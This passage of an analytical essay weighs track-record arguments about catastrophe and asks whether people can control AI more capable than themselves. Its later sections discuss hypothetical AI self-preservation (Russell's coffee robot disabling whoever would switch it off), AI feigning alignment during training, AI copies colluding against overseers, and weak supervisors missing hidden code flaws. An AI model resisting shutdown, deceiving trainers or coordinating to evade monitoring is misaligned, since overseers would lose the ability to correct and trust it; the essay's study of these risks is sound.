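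An objector could reply that the inhabitants were bound to find that they had survived, because if they had died, nobody would be there to notice. People on a very dangerous planet and people on a safe one both look back on an unbroken record of survival. On this view, the inhabitants can't infer from their survival which planet they live on, so they should still give the high risk a probability of 50%.

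Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this problem in *Anthropic Shadow*, where "anthropic" means "relating to human existence". The shadow consists of the catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past, because such a catastrophe would have prevented them from existing. In their view, if a type of catastrophe would be sure to kill everyone, people can't use the historical record to estimate how likely it is.

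Ćirković and colleagues also discuss catastrophes that people might survive. Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 planets like ours, about 50 have an eruption in that time and 50 don't. People survive on only five of the 50 planets with an eruption, so 55 planets still have people, and only five of those, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. They conclude that people who rely on their own history will underestimate such dangers.

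In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) apply similar reasoning to disasters that could destroy the whole planet. They argue that life's survival on Earth for almost four billion years does not by itself show that such disasters are rare. They use the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could prevent their formation. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters are rare.

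Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow distorts their own limits on the risk of natural extinction. They assumed that a species needs time to develop science before it can study its past. If the risk of extinction were very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so unusually fast, so they would look back on a shorter history than humans do. In the simplest model, correcting for the shadow changed the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tended to develop. In other models, the distortion becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible.

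### Why survival still counts as evidence

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we couldn't have had different evidence.

He illustrates this with a woman who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, which tells her almost nothing about small ones because they would have slipped through. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but in the second she still has evidence about whether the pond has any.

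For the volcanoes, Thomas imagines a man called Jacob who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays quiet. If Jacob hadn't watched the coin, the silence would suggest that there were few heads. But he has counted the heads, so the silence adds nothing and he should base his estimate on the count. Heads correspond to eruptions and barks to fatal eruptions. People who know how many eruptions have occurred should estimate the risk of eruptions from that number, even though no eruption was fatal.

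The obvious objection is that people can hear a dog bark or see either result of a coin flip, but nobody can observe their own extinction. A defender of the anthropic shadow makes this point in the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post that uses the shadow to dismiss the poor record of doomsday predictions.

Thomas deals with this by adding a Martian named Jill, who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Jill would still exist if a volcano had killed everyone on Earth, so her observations have no anthropic shadow. She sees that humans have survived for a long time and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows all the same facts about its history. The only relevant difference between them is who they are, which is not evidence about volcanoes. If Jill should conclude that the risk is low, so should Jack.

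The calculation that gave 5.5 is wrong because it ignores how few people survive on very dangerous planets. Ćirković and colleagues are right that those survivors see fewer eruptions than they should expect. Suppose people look back over 22 million years and find two eruptions, a rate of 9% per million years. Survivors on planets where the true rate is 50% would typically find about two as well. But a record of two eruptions and no extinction is about 5,000 times more likely if the true rate is 9% than if it is 50%. Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how likely something was before the latest piece of evidence.

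His argument is convincing, but he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to reason when an event affects how many people exist, as extinction does but an ordinary coin toss does not.

People can't look back on a catastrophe that left no survivors, but this bias, called the anthropic shadow, would matter little for nuclear weapons because most nuclear wars would probably leave many people alive to record them. The 81 years without nuclear war are weak evidence because the period is short and the risk keeps changing. They would be equally weak evidence for an observer whose existence didn't depend on human survival.

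### What near misses add

The yearly risk of accidental nuclear war is the number of dangerous incidents per year multiplied by the chance that an incident leads to war. A record of safe years gives information only about the product. Near misses let us examine the two factors separately. Survivorship bias doesn't hide near misses, because people survived to record them.

Just counting near misses hardly changes the estimated risk of war. If there had been 20 serious false alarms in 80 years and none had led to war, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 22 chance, or 4.5%, that the next one would. At one false alarm every four years, the yearly risk would be about 1.1%, almost the same as the estimate from counting years.

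The details of each false alarm are more useful than the fact that none led to war. If several safeguards remained each time, the chance that the next false alarm leads to war is probably far below 4.5%, but if only one remained, as at Goldsboro, the chance may be higher.

### Choosing examples that turned out well

Survival can still mislead people who choose their examples by outcome, a mistake known as survivorship bias. Thomas describes a man who looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, since nobody alive at 100 has had a fatal heart attack, whatever they eat. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would have been impressive.

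Some well-known defenders of AI choose their examples in the same way. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen compared fears about AI to the myth of Prometheus. He argued that fire can burn down cities but also became the foundation of civilisation, and that people have a deep-rooted fear of their own technology. In a public debate that year, Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

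These examples show that people sometimes worry too much, but not how often, because Andreessen and LeCun picked technologies that most people now consider worth having. Anyone could make an opposite list of warnings that were right, such as those from doctors about tobacco, public health experts about leaded petrol, and engineers about particular aircraft. People don't usually remember these warnings as foolish panics, so lists of past panics leave them out.

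Even coffee, a favourite example of a harmless thing that people once feared, wasn't feared only for its effects on health. In 1675 King Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses because he thought people used them to plot against the government. The fact that coffee is safe to drink doesn't show that he was wrong. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before they stormed the Bastille.

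A fair test would require someone to list warnings before knowing how they turned out, including forgotten minor ones, and to count disasters that nobody warned about. The cases that both sides usually cite in arguments about AI don't come from such a list.

### Failed prophecies

Predictions that humanity or civilisation will end are a narrower group than worries about new technology, and so far they have all been wrong. A defender of the anthropic shadow could say that they had to be, since nobody would be around to record a correct one. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* suggests that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting the end of the world.

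If Thomas is right, this is a mistake. If the preachers were good at predicting extinction, we would probably be dead, so our survival is evidence against them. But if people had made 20 independent predictions of extinction, each with a 10% chance of coming true, there would still be a 12% chance that all of them failed. Twenty failures make it very unlikely that such predictions come true half the time, but they can't show that the next one has less than a 1% chance.

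A warning of danger can be right even if no catastrophe follows. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann warned that by 1980 the world would be dangerously small for the explosives that people could make. There had been no catastrophe by 1980, but the danger he predicted was real, because the superpowers had enough nuclear weapons to devastate each other within an hour. He also thought that burning coal and oil might already be warming the planet. Yet he ended the essay with a brief version of the track-record argument, writing that the most hopeful answer was that humans had faced similar tests before and seemed able to come through them.

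Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in 2026, is the fullest recent case against predictions of technological apocalypse. He traces popular fears of one to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through aerial bombing. After 1945 people feared radiation from nuclear war, then mass starvation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming, and now many fear AI.

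Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a similar pattern. Experts first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Then some of them claim, with much weaker evidence, that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists repeat the claim without the experts' caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. The weak step is going from saying a disaster is possible to saying it could happen soon, and he thinks people who warn about AI do this too.

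This is a useful criticism of warnings with vague arguments and confident dates. It has problems as a count of failed predictions, because bombers did destroy cities as Baldwin predicted, even though civilisation didn't end. Landau-Taylor replies that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. That shows Europe could recover from destruction on this scale, which is less reassuring than a record of false alarms.

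People also prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. Landau-Taylor mentions that industry replaced ozone-destroying chemicals, and says that the normal operation of industry could solve such problems. But industry replaced CFCs under a treaty that governments adopted after scientists warned them, so this isn't an example of a failed prophecy.

The argument from failed prophecies is strongest as a reason to start by giving any new prediction of doom a low probability. People have made many such predictions, which attract attention whether or not they are good, and most were wrong or greatly exaggerated. Palladium's essay mostly supports this modest conclusion, and Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He also thinks that technology becomes more destructive over time and that we are surely closer to an apocalypse than people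 were in 1918.

Evidence can raise a low starting probability. Suppose someone gives a new warning of extinction a probability of 1 in 1,000, then finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if the warning is true than if it is false. The probability rises to about 9%, which is easily high enough to justify serious precautions. Someone who stops at 1 in 1,000 without looking at the evidence has misused the record.

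### Which past cases are like AI?

To estimate a starting probability, we need a reference class, which is a set of past cases to compare with the new one. AI fits several. If we group warnings about AI with predictions of the end of the world, the record suggests that there is little to worry about. If we treat AI as a profitable product that some experts consider dangerous, it resembles leaded petrol, and the experts were right about that. If we treat it as a newly arrived competitor with better tools and faster learning, the past cases include humans' effect on the mammoths and perhaps the Neanderthals, and the record looks very bad.

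We can't use statistics alone to decide which past cases to compare with AI. The more closely a case has to resemble AI, the fewer cases qualify, and if every similarity is required, the class contains only AI and has no record. A very broad class has plenty of cases, but most of them have little to do with the question. For example, the number of religious sects that wrongly expected the Last Judgement is poor evidence about whether a computer system will obey its operators.

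People therefore need to explain why the similarity they have chosen matters. With natural dangers this is easy, because an asteroid today threatens the Earth in the same way as an asteroid 100,000 years ago. With AI, which similarity matters depends on how the danger would arise and what would stop it, so a reference class can't replace an argument about those things.

### Bostrom's urn

New inventions may also differ from earlier ones in ways that past successes don't reveal. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

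Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. They turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

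People were lucky that plutonium is hard to produce, which Szilard could not have known in advance, just as they were lucky that refrigerator makers used chlorine and not bromine. Bostrom goes further and says that humanity has avoided a black ball because "We have just been lucky", and not because its technology policy was especially careful or wise. This understates what people did after nuclear weapons were invented, since inspectors and treaties helped to keep the number of nuclear states small.

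His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The change would have to be away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", the present state of the world, which has three features:

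- governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts;
- there is no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The record of past inventions can't justify that confidence. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 balls and none was black. If every draw carries the same unknown risk, Laplace's rule gives a chance of only about 0.1% that the next ball is black, but about 50% that at least one of the next 1,000 is. A long list of safe inventions is therefore much stronger evidence that the next invention will be safe than that all future inventions will be.

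Treating every invention as equally risky may also be too optimistic. People tend to make the easier inventions first, and later ones build on them and are often more powerful. A stone axe could kill one person at a time, so surviving thousands of years of stone axes is little evidence that humanity will survive hydrogen bombs. On the other hand, people can sometimes examine a technology's risks before they develop it, as biologists did when they paused their experiments with recombinant DNA.

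The same technology can be a black ball for one group and not for another. Bostrom notes that the European inventions which made ocean travel and conquest possible could be regarded as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those peoples had also survived every earlier danger, but they could not have predicted the danger of the ships from that record.

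## Can people stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves?

People who expect humans to lose control of AI often appeal to the same history as people who expect them to keep it. The mathematician Alan Turing did so in 1951. In a lecture in Manchester, he said that once machines could think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. In a BBC talk the same year, he compared the danger to that of pigs or rats superseding humans. He thought nobody worried about pigs and rats because people had lived with them for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. That reason for not worrying does not apply to AI, which improves every year.

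### The second species argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests, hunting and national parks.

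AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they have better cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with better cognitive abilities than humans appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument and set it out more carefully in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). On his account, four things must be true: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals will conflict with what people want, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future as a result. The shorter version goes straight from greater ability to loss of control, whereas in Ngo's version someone could accept that AI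 will be more intelligent than people and still reject the conclusion.

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) thinks machines are starting to surpass human intelligence, or soon will. His pet rabbit once bit his finger by accident. A tiger would have killed him, which is why people generally keep pets they can physically restrain. Nobody has had to apply this rule to intelligence, because humans have always been the most intelligent beings around. Smith concludes that "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives, because he expects humans to lose that position within a couple of years.

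Tigers can easily kill their keepers, but they don't rule people; zoos keep them in cages. For the comparison to hold, Smith has to assume that people can cage tigers because people are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent being could therefore cage people.

Both arguments start from the fact that humans came to dominate physically stronger animals. The optimist concludes that humans tend to win, and the pessimist concludes that the more capable species tends to win. The history of predators isn't enough to tell which is right, because humans were also the more capable species in every contest with a predator.

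### Elephants, calculators and culture

AI Impacts lists three objections to the idea that cognitive ability explains human dominance. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense. Chimpanzees are an even better example, because they are among the cleverest animals on Earth but are endangered, while rats live in almost every city.

These examples show that the cleverer animal does not always rule. Someone who makes the second species argument can accept this and claim only that intelligence brings dominance above some threshold, where a species can make weapons, plan years ahead and organise thousands of strangers. But only humans have crossed such a threshold, so there is only one case to generalise from. Optimists have the same problem, because the only species past the threshold that humans are known to have faced were other kinds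 of human, such as the Neanderthals, who are now extinct.

Another objection is that "cognitive abilities" is too vague. A calculator is better at sums than any human, but that gives it no control over people. Ngo avoids this problem by referring only to the tasks "by which we maintain and exert that control". These presumably include persuading people, planning, making money, designing weapons and breaking into computers. An AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still be bad at most of them, so people might keep control by staying better at something essential. But an AI might not need to be better at everything. For example, if it could break into any computer, it may not need to be good at making speeches.

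The remaining objection is that human power comes from culture rather than individual brains, which also best explains how humans overcame predators. If so, a single brilliant machine could be as helpless as Franklin's sailors, who lacked the local knowledge needed to survive in the Arctic.

But AI systems can use culture too. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, so they begin with knowledge that took humans thousands of years to build up. They use tools, write notes for one another and divide up work. Ngo points out that software is also very easy to copy. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but a company can copy a trained AI, with all its skills, as quickly as it copies any other file. If one copy learns something useful, developers can train the others to do it as well.

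AI systems still lack much of human culture. Much practical knowledge, such as how to sew caribou skin so that it keeps out the wind, isn't written down, and people learn it by watching and trying. AI systems also depend on people to make their chips and keep the electricity running. Even so, the culture objection supports the pessimist's case. If humans beat lions because they could pass on improvements faster than lions could adapt, the danger is a large population of AI systems that pass on improvements faster than people do.

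### Does intelligence bring a wish to rule?

Ngo's argument also depends on AI having goals that conflict with human ones, and Yann LeCun thinks people assume this far too easily. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate, so nobody has to build that drive into an intelligent machine. Natural selection gave our ancestors both because they lived in groups where high status helped them survive and reproduce. Baboons and wolves also compete for rank, but LeCun thinks orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, have no drive to dominate.

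LeCun adds that even among humans, the most intelligent people are not usually in charge. Heads of laboratories direct scientists who are cleverer than they are, and politicians direct economists and generals. He expects people to work with AI as a boss works with a very able staff.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar case for years. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes in Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015). He attributes despots and serial killers to the evolution of one species of primate. He also notes that prophets of AI doom rarely imagine a machine that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. In *We're told to fear robots*, Popular Science's extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that people fear a robot takeover because they confuse intelligence with a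 will to power.

In an online exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell argued that a machine doesn't need a drive to dominate in order to resist people. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, but it can press a button that disables that person first. Even without hatred or a survival instinct, the robot's best plan is to press the button, because it can't fetch coffee when it is switched off. LeCun replied that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that they would correct mistakes as they found them.

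Prehistory supports Russell on the narrow point that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one without wishing to dominate it. People hunted mammoths for meat, with no wish to rule over them, and the mammoths died out.

LeCun is right, though, that Russell built the conflict into his example by giving the robot only one goal. A person sent to fetch coffee doesn't attack anyone who might stop them, because they care about other things too. An AI that had learned ordinary human limits along with its task might not either. So the question is whether developers can reliably make an AI that respects such limits, even when it is capable enough to get around them.

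### Pinker against Alexander

Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026 in a public quarrel with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to share human aims, cures most diseases and ends poverty. In 2030 it decides that people are in its way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three.

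On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

In the first of the letter's four arguments, Pinker says that every form of intelligence handles some kinds of problem well and others badly. He adds that it needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. He objects to treating intelligence as a scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing AI.

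Alexander answered on his blog soon afterwards that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever philosophers think the word means. Critics once noticed that early models couldn't add one trophy to two trophies on a table. GPT-4 could, and later models solved much harder problems. He argues that nobody has given a good reason why this improvement should stop just before human level.

Alexander also disputes that abilities are as separate as Pinker suggests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. Alexander cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats and primates. He also cites work on AI by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the differences between models' test scores. He compares Pinker's view to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never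 be larger than humans. Its argument was that a thing can be large in some ways and small in others, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

Alexander has the stronger argument in this part of the dispute. AI can surpass people in the respects that matter without surpassing them in every respect, and it has improved greatly since 2019. But a common factor among AI models shows only that better models tend to be better at many things, which may not include the skills people use to stay in charge. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, an earlier email exchange with Pinker, Hanania suggests that arguments about g have led people to imagine a single scale that ranks every species and machine.

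Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. Thought alone can't show exactly what a new drug will do in the human body, and a trial takes months however clever the researchers are. The need for experiments would slow down even a superintelligent AI in biology or engineering, and could give people time to react. It would help much less with software or persuasion, where an AI can try thousands of things in a day and see at once what works.

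Pinker and Alexander both accept that AI is dangerous. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of Pinker's letter, reports that he admits he underestimated both the abilities of language models and the recklessness of the companies that release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in Rand's voice, concludes that both think AI should be regulated, not banned, and that they disagree only about what kind of machine it is. She also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". This criticism is fair because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds,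 but it applies equally to a confident claim that they are close to zero.

### Apes did not design humans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the second species argument as a short way to explain the danger, and sums it up as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He also calls it very far from airtight. One important difference is that people shape AI, whereas apes did not design early humans, choose what they would want, or test thousands of them and keep the friendliest.

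Selection of this kind can work even when nobody understands the mechanism. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only those least afraid of people or least aggressive towards them. By the sixth generation, some of the pups whimpered for attention and licked their handlers like dogs. Belyaev didn't know which genes he was changing. But a fox can't work out that acting tame will let it breed, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might behave well in training because it understands what its trainers are looking for. The trainers would then have selected for skill at pretending.

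Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, shows why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that its user would like its plan (worth +10) and a 40% chance that the user would hate it (worth −10). If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets the user stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine whose only goal is to do what the user wants therefore does best by letting the user decide whether to switch it off.

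This result assumes that the user never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, and that the machine is right about its plans with probability p. The value of waiting is then 10p − 10e, and the value of going ahead is 20p − 10. Waiting is better only if e is smaller than 1 − p, which means that the user makes mistakes less often than the machine. A machine that is 60% confident should therefore defer to a user who is wrong up to 40% of the time, while one that is 99% confident should defer only to a user who is wrong no more than 1% of the time.

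So this reason for obedience gets weaker as the machine gets better, even if the machine's goals exactly match its user's. If the machine is confident but wrong about what the user wants, it will resist correction when correction matters most. People design the machine, which is an advantage apes never had, but they would still need some way to keep control when the design has gone wrong.

### Politicians, shareholders and experts

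People have a lot of experience directing others who know more than they do. Economists call someone who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. Delegating is difficult because the agent may want something different from the principal and usually knows more about the job. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of this problem into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on proving they can be trusted, and the loss that remains after both. In a normal business, the remaining loss is small enough that hiring people is still worthwhile.

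In October 1962 the heads of the American armed forces advised President Kennedy to bomb Cuba and then invade it. They knew far more about war than he did, but he overruled them and ordered a naval blockade. Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about, so the generals' plan could have been disastrous. Kennedy could overrule his generals without out-arguing them on military matters because he had other advisers who disagreed with them, and because the generals accepted that the decision was his.

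Politicians also rely on people outside the government to tell them when something is wrong. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that the US Congress mostly waits for voters, companies and pressure groups to complain about government agencies instead of inspecting the agencies itself. They compared this to waiting for a fire alarm instead of sending out patrols. It lets amateurs supervise experts with little effort, but it works only if people can tell when they have been harmed, and parents could not tell that breathing lead from petrol was harming their children.

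Shareholders are in a weaker position than presidents, because most of them know little about the company they own. They depend on auditors, who sometimes fail them. The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after its managers had hidden large debts in partnerships that its finance chief controlled. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts while earning millions of dollars from Enron for other services. Courts later sent several executives to prison, but the shareholders had already lost almost all of their investment.

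The economist Robin Hanson has argued that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect disaster when the agent is cleverer than the principal. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined that research in 2020 and found that it gives little support to either side. Its models nearly always assume that the principal can enforce a contract. A lawyer may be much cleverer than a client, but the client can still go to court. If an AI were powerful enough to ignore the court, these models would no longer apply.

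LeCun's example of the boss with clever staff has the same limitation. A brilliant scientist obeys a less brilliant head of laboratory partly because the rest of society supports the arrangement. The scientist needs a salary, can't do much alone, and would face the police for taking over the building. The head of the laboratory controls one scientist with the help of millions of other people, most of whom are about as intelligent as the scientist. To be comparable to AI, the staff would have to be cleverer than the whole of society.

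### Why armies obey, and when they stop

Armies are a harder test, because soldiers could take power by force if enough of them agreed to. In many countries they never try. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces fighting in Korea and had publicly challenged the president's policy. MacArthur was a war hero and Truman was unpopular, but MacArthur knew his officers would obey the president, and he gave up his command and went home.

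Soldiers have often tried to seize power. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to overthrow a government. Just under half (227) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. There were about 145 independent countries on average in those years, so the chance of an attempt was roughly 5% per country per year. More than two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and Latin America, and some countries had none.

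The figures show that a weaker party can control a stronger one for generations, but that this control fails quite often. We can't infer from them what happens when the stronger party is also more intelligent, because military officers are not generally more intelligent than the civilian leaders they answer to.

Coup plotters also face a coordination problem that AI systems may not have. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers in a coup want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Each soldier's choice depends on what they expect the others to do, so plotters rush to seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. A government can survive because its opponents can't trust each other. But copies of the same AI model would have much less trouble predicting one another, and might reach the same decision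 without a broadcast to coordinate them.

Rulers have also tried to solve the problem by raising soldiers to be loyal, and the Mamluks of Egypt are a case relevant to AI. Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, did not trust his other troops, so he bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and had them converted to Islam and trained as cavalry. They had no families in Egypt and owed everything to him. He housed his best regiment on an island in the Nile.

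The Mamluks were excellent soldiers and loyal to al-Salih. He died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt, and his Mamluks led the defeat of the crusaders a few months later. His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving important posts to his own followers. In May 1250 the Mamluks murdered him. One of them, Aybak, soon became sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

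Al-Salih had shaped his Mamluk soldiers more thoroughly than most employers could shape their workers, and they stayed loyal for as long as he lived. But they were loyal to him and not to his dynasty, and nobody could see the difference until he died. By then his family needed the Mamluks, who were the best troops in Egypt, and had no other force strong enough to stop them.

The Ottomans had similar trouble with their own slave soldiers, the Janissaries, who murdered Sultan Osman II in 1622 when he was thinking of replacing them. The Ottomans regained control two centuries later, in 1826, when Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps. He needed another armed force to do it. He had spent years building up artillery units loyal to him, and they fired on the Janissaries' barracks.

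### What the weaker party needs

In these cases, weaker parties stayed in charge when they could see what the stronger party was doing, replace it, set rivals against it and call on someone else to enforce the rules. Truman could do all four, while Turanshah could do almost none. It is uncertain how many of these things people could do with a highly capable AI.

People can watch an AI much more closely than they can watch an employee. Developers can record everything it writes, run the same test a thousand times and look at the calculations inside it. But they also have to understand what they see, just as a manager has to be able to read code to learn much from watching a programmer write it.

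In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than the model that supplied the answers, and with the best method it reached about the level of GPT-3.5, which is between the two in ability. This is encouraging because it suggests that a strong model can learn the intended task from a weak supervisor's flawed answers. But nothing in the experiment gave GPT-4 an incentive to deceive its supervisor.

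In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues studied deception using games in which a weaker AI tries to catch or out-argue a stronger one. They measured the gap in skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in eleven games. At that gap, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate but only 10% of the time when the supervisor had to find a flaw hidden in code. A supervisor who misses nine out of ten deliberate flaws is not in control of a programmer, but these were artificial games, and real supervisors can combine several methods.

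**Replacement.** A company can switch off a model and go back to an older one, which is much easier than dismissing an army. This gets harder as people come to depend on the model. If hospitals, banks and power stations all run on the same AI, switching it off could do more damage than leaving it on, and the people who used to do the work may have forgotten how. Turanshah's family depended on the Mamluks in the same way. Replacing one AI with another also doesn't help if both have the same fault, as they might if the developers trained them in the same way.

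Developers can have one AI check another's work, much as Kennedy used civilian advisers as a check on his generals. This works only if the two AIs don't cooperate against the people overseeing them. Human rivals usually have competing careers and ambitions, but two copies of one model don't, and even models from different companies learn from much the same data. Governments that divide their armies to prevent coups also make them fight badly, and companies racing to build the best AI may not want to accept a similar loss of effectiveness.

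Courts and police can act against a company that builds or uses a dangerous AI, which gives the company a reason to be careful. They can't threaten the AI itself with prison, but for now people can cut the power to a data centre, and machines depend on human workers for repairs and new chips. This makes human society stronger than the AI it supervises, as a court is stronger than the people it judges. That advantage shrinks as machines take over repairs and chipmaking, or as police and courts come to rely on the AI they are supposed to restrain.

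For now, people have some control over AI in all four ways, and the strongest is probably their ability to replace it. None of the four requires people to be cleverer than the AI. But a more capable AI would be better at hiding what it does, making itself indispensable and cooperating with other AI systems, so people would have to strengthen all four as AI improves to keep the control they have.

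### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep more intelligent machines submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A mother finds her baby's crying hard to bear, and evolution has made her care about the baby. Hinton thinks developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it will look after people even when it is far more capable than they are.

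LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, which is to build AI that can act only towards the goals people give it, within fixed limits. But LeCun wants people to stay in charge, whereas Hinton's proposal would leave them with only the kind of influence a baby has over its mother. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't choose its food, its doctor or where it lives, and it can't correct her bad decisions.

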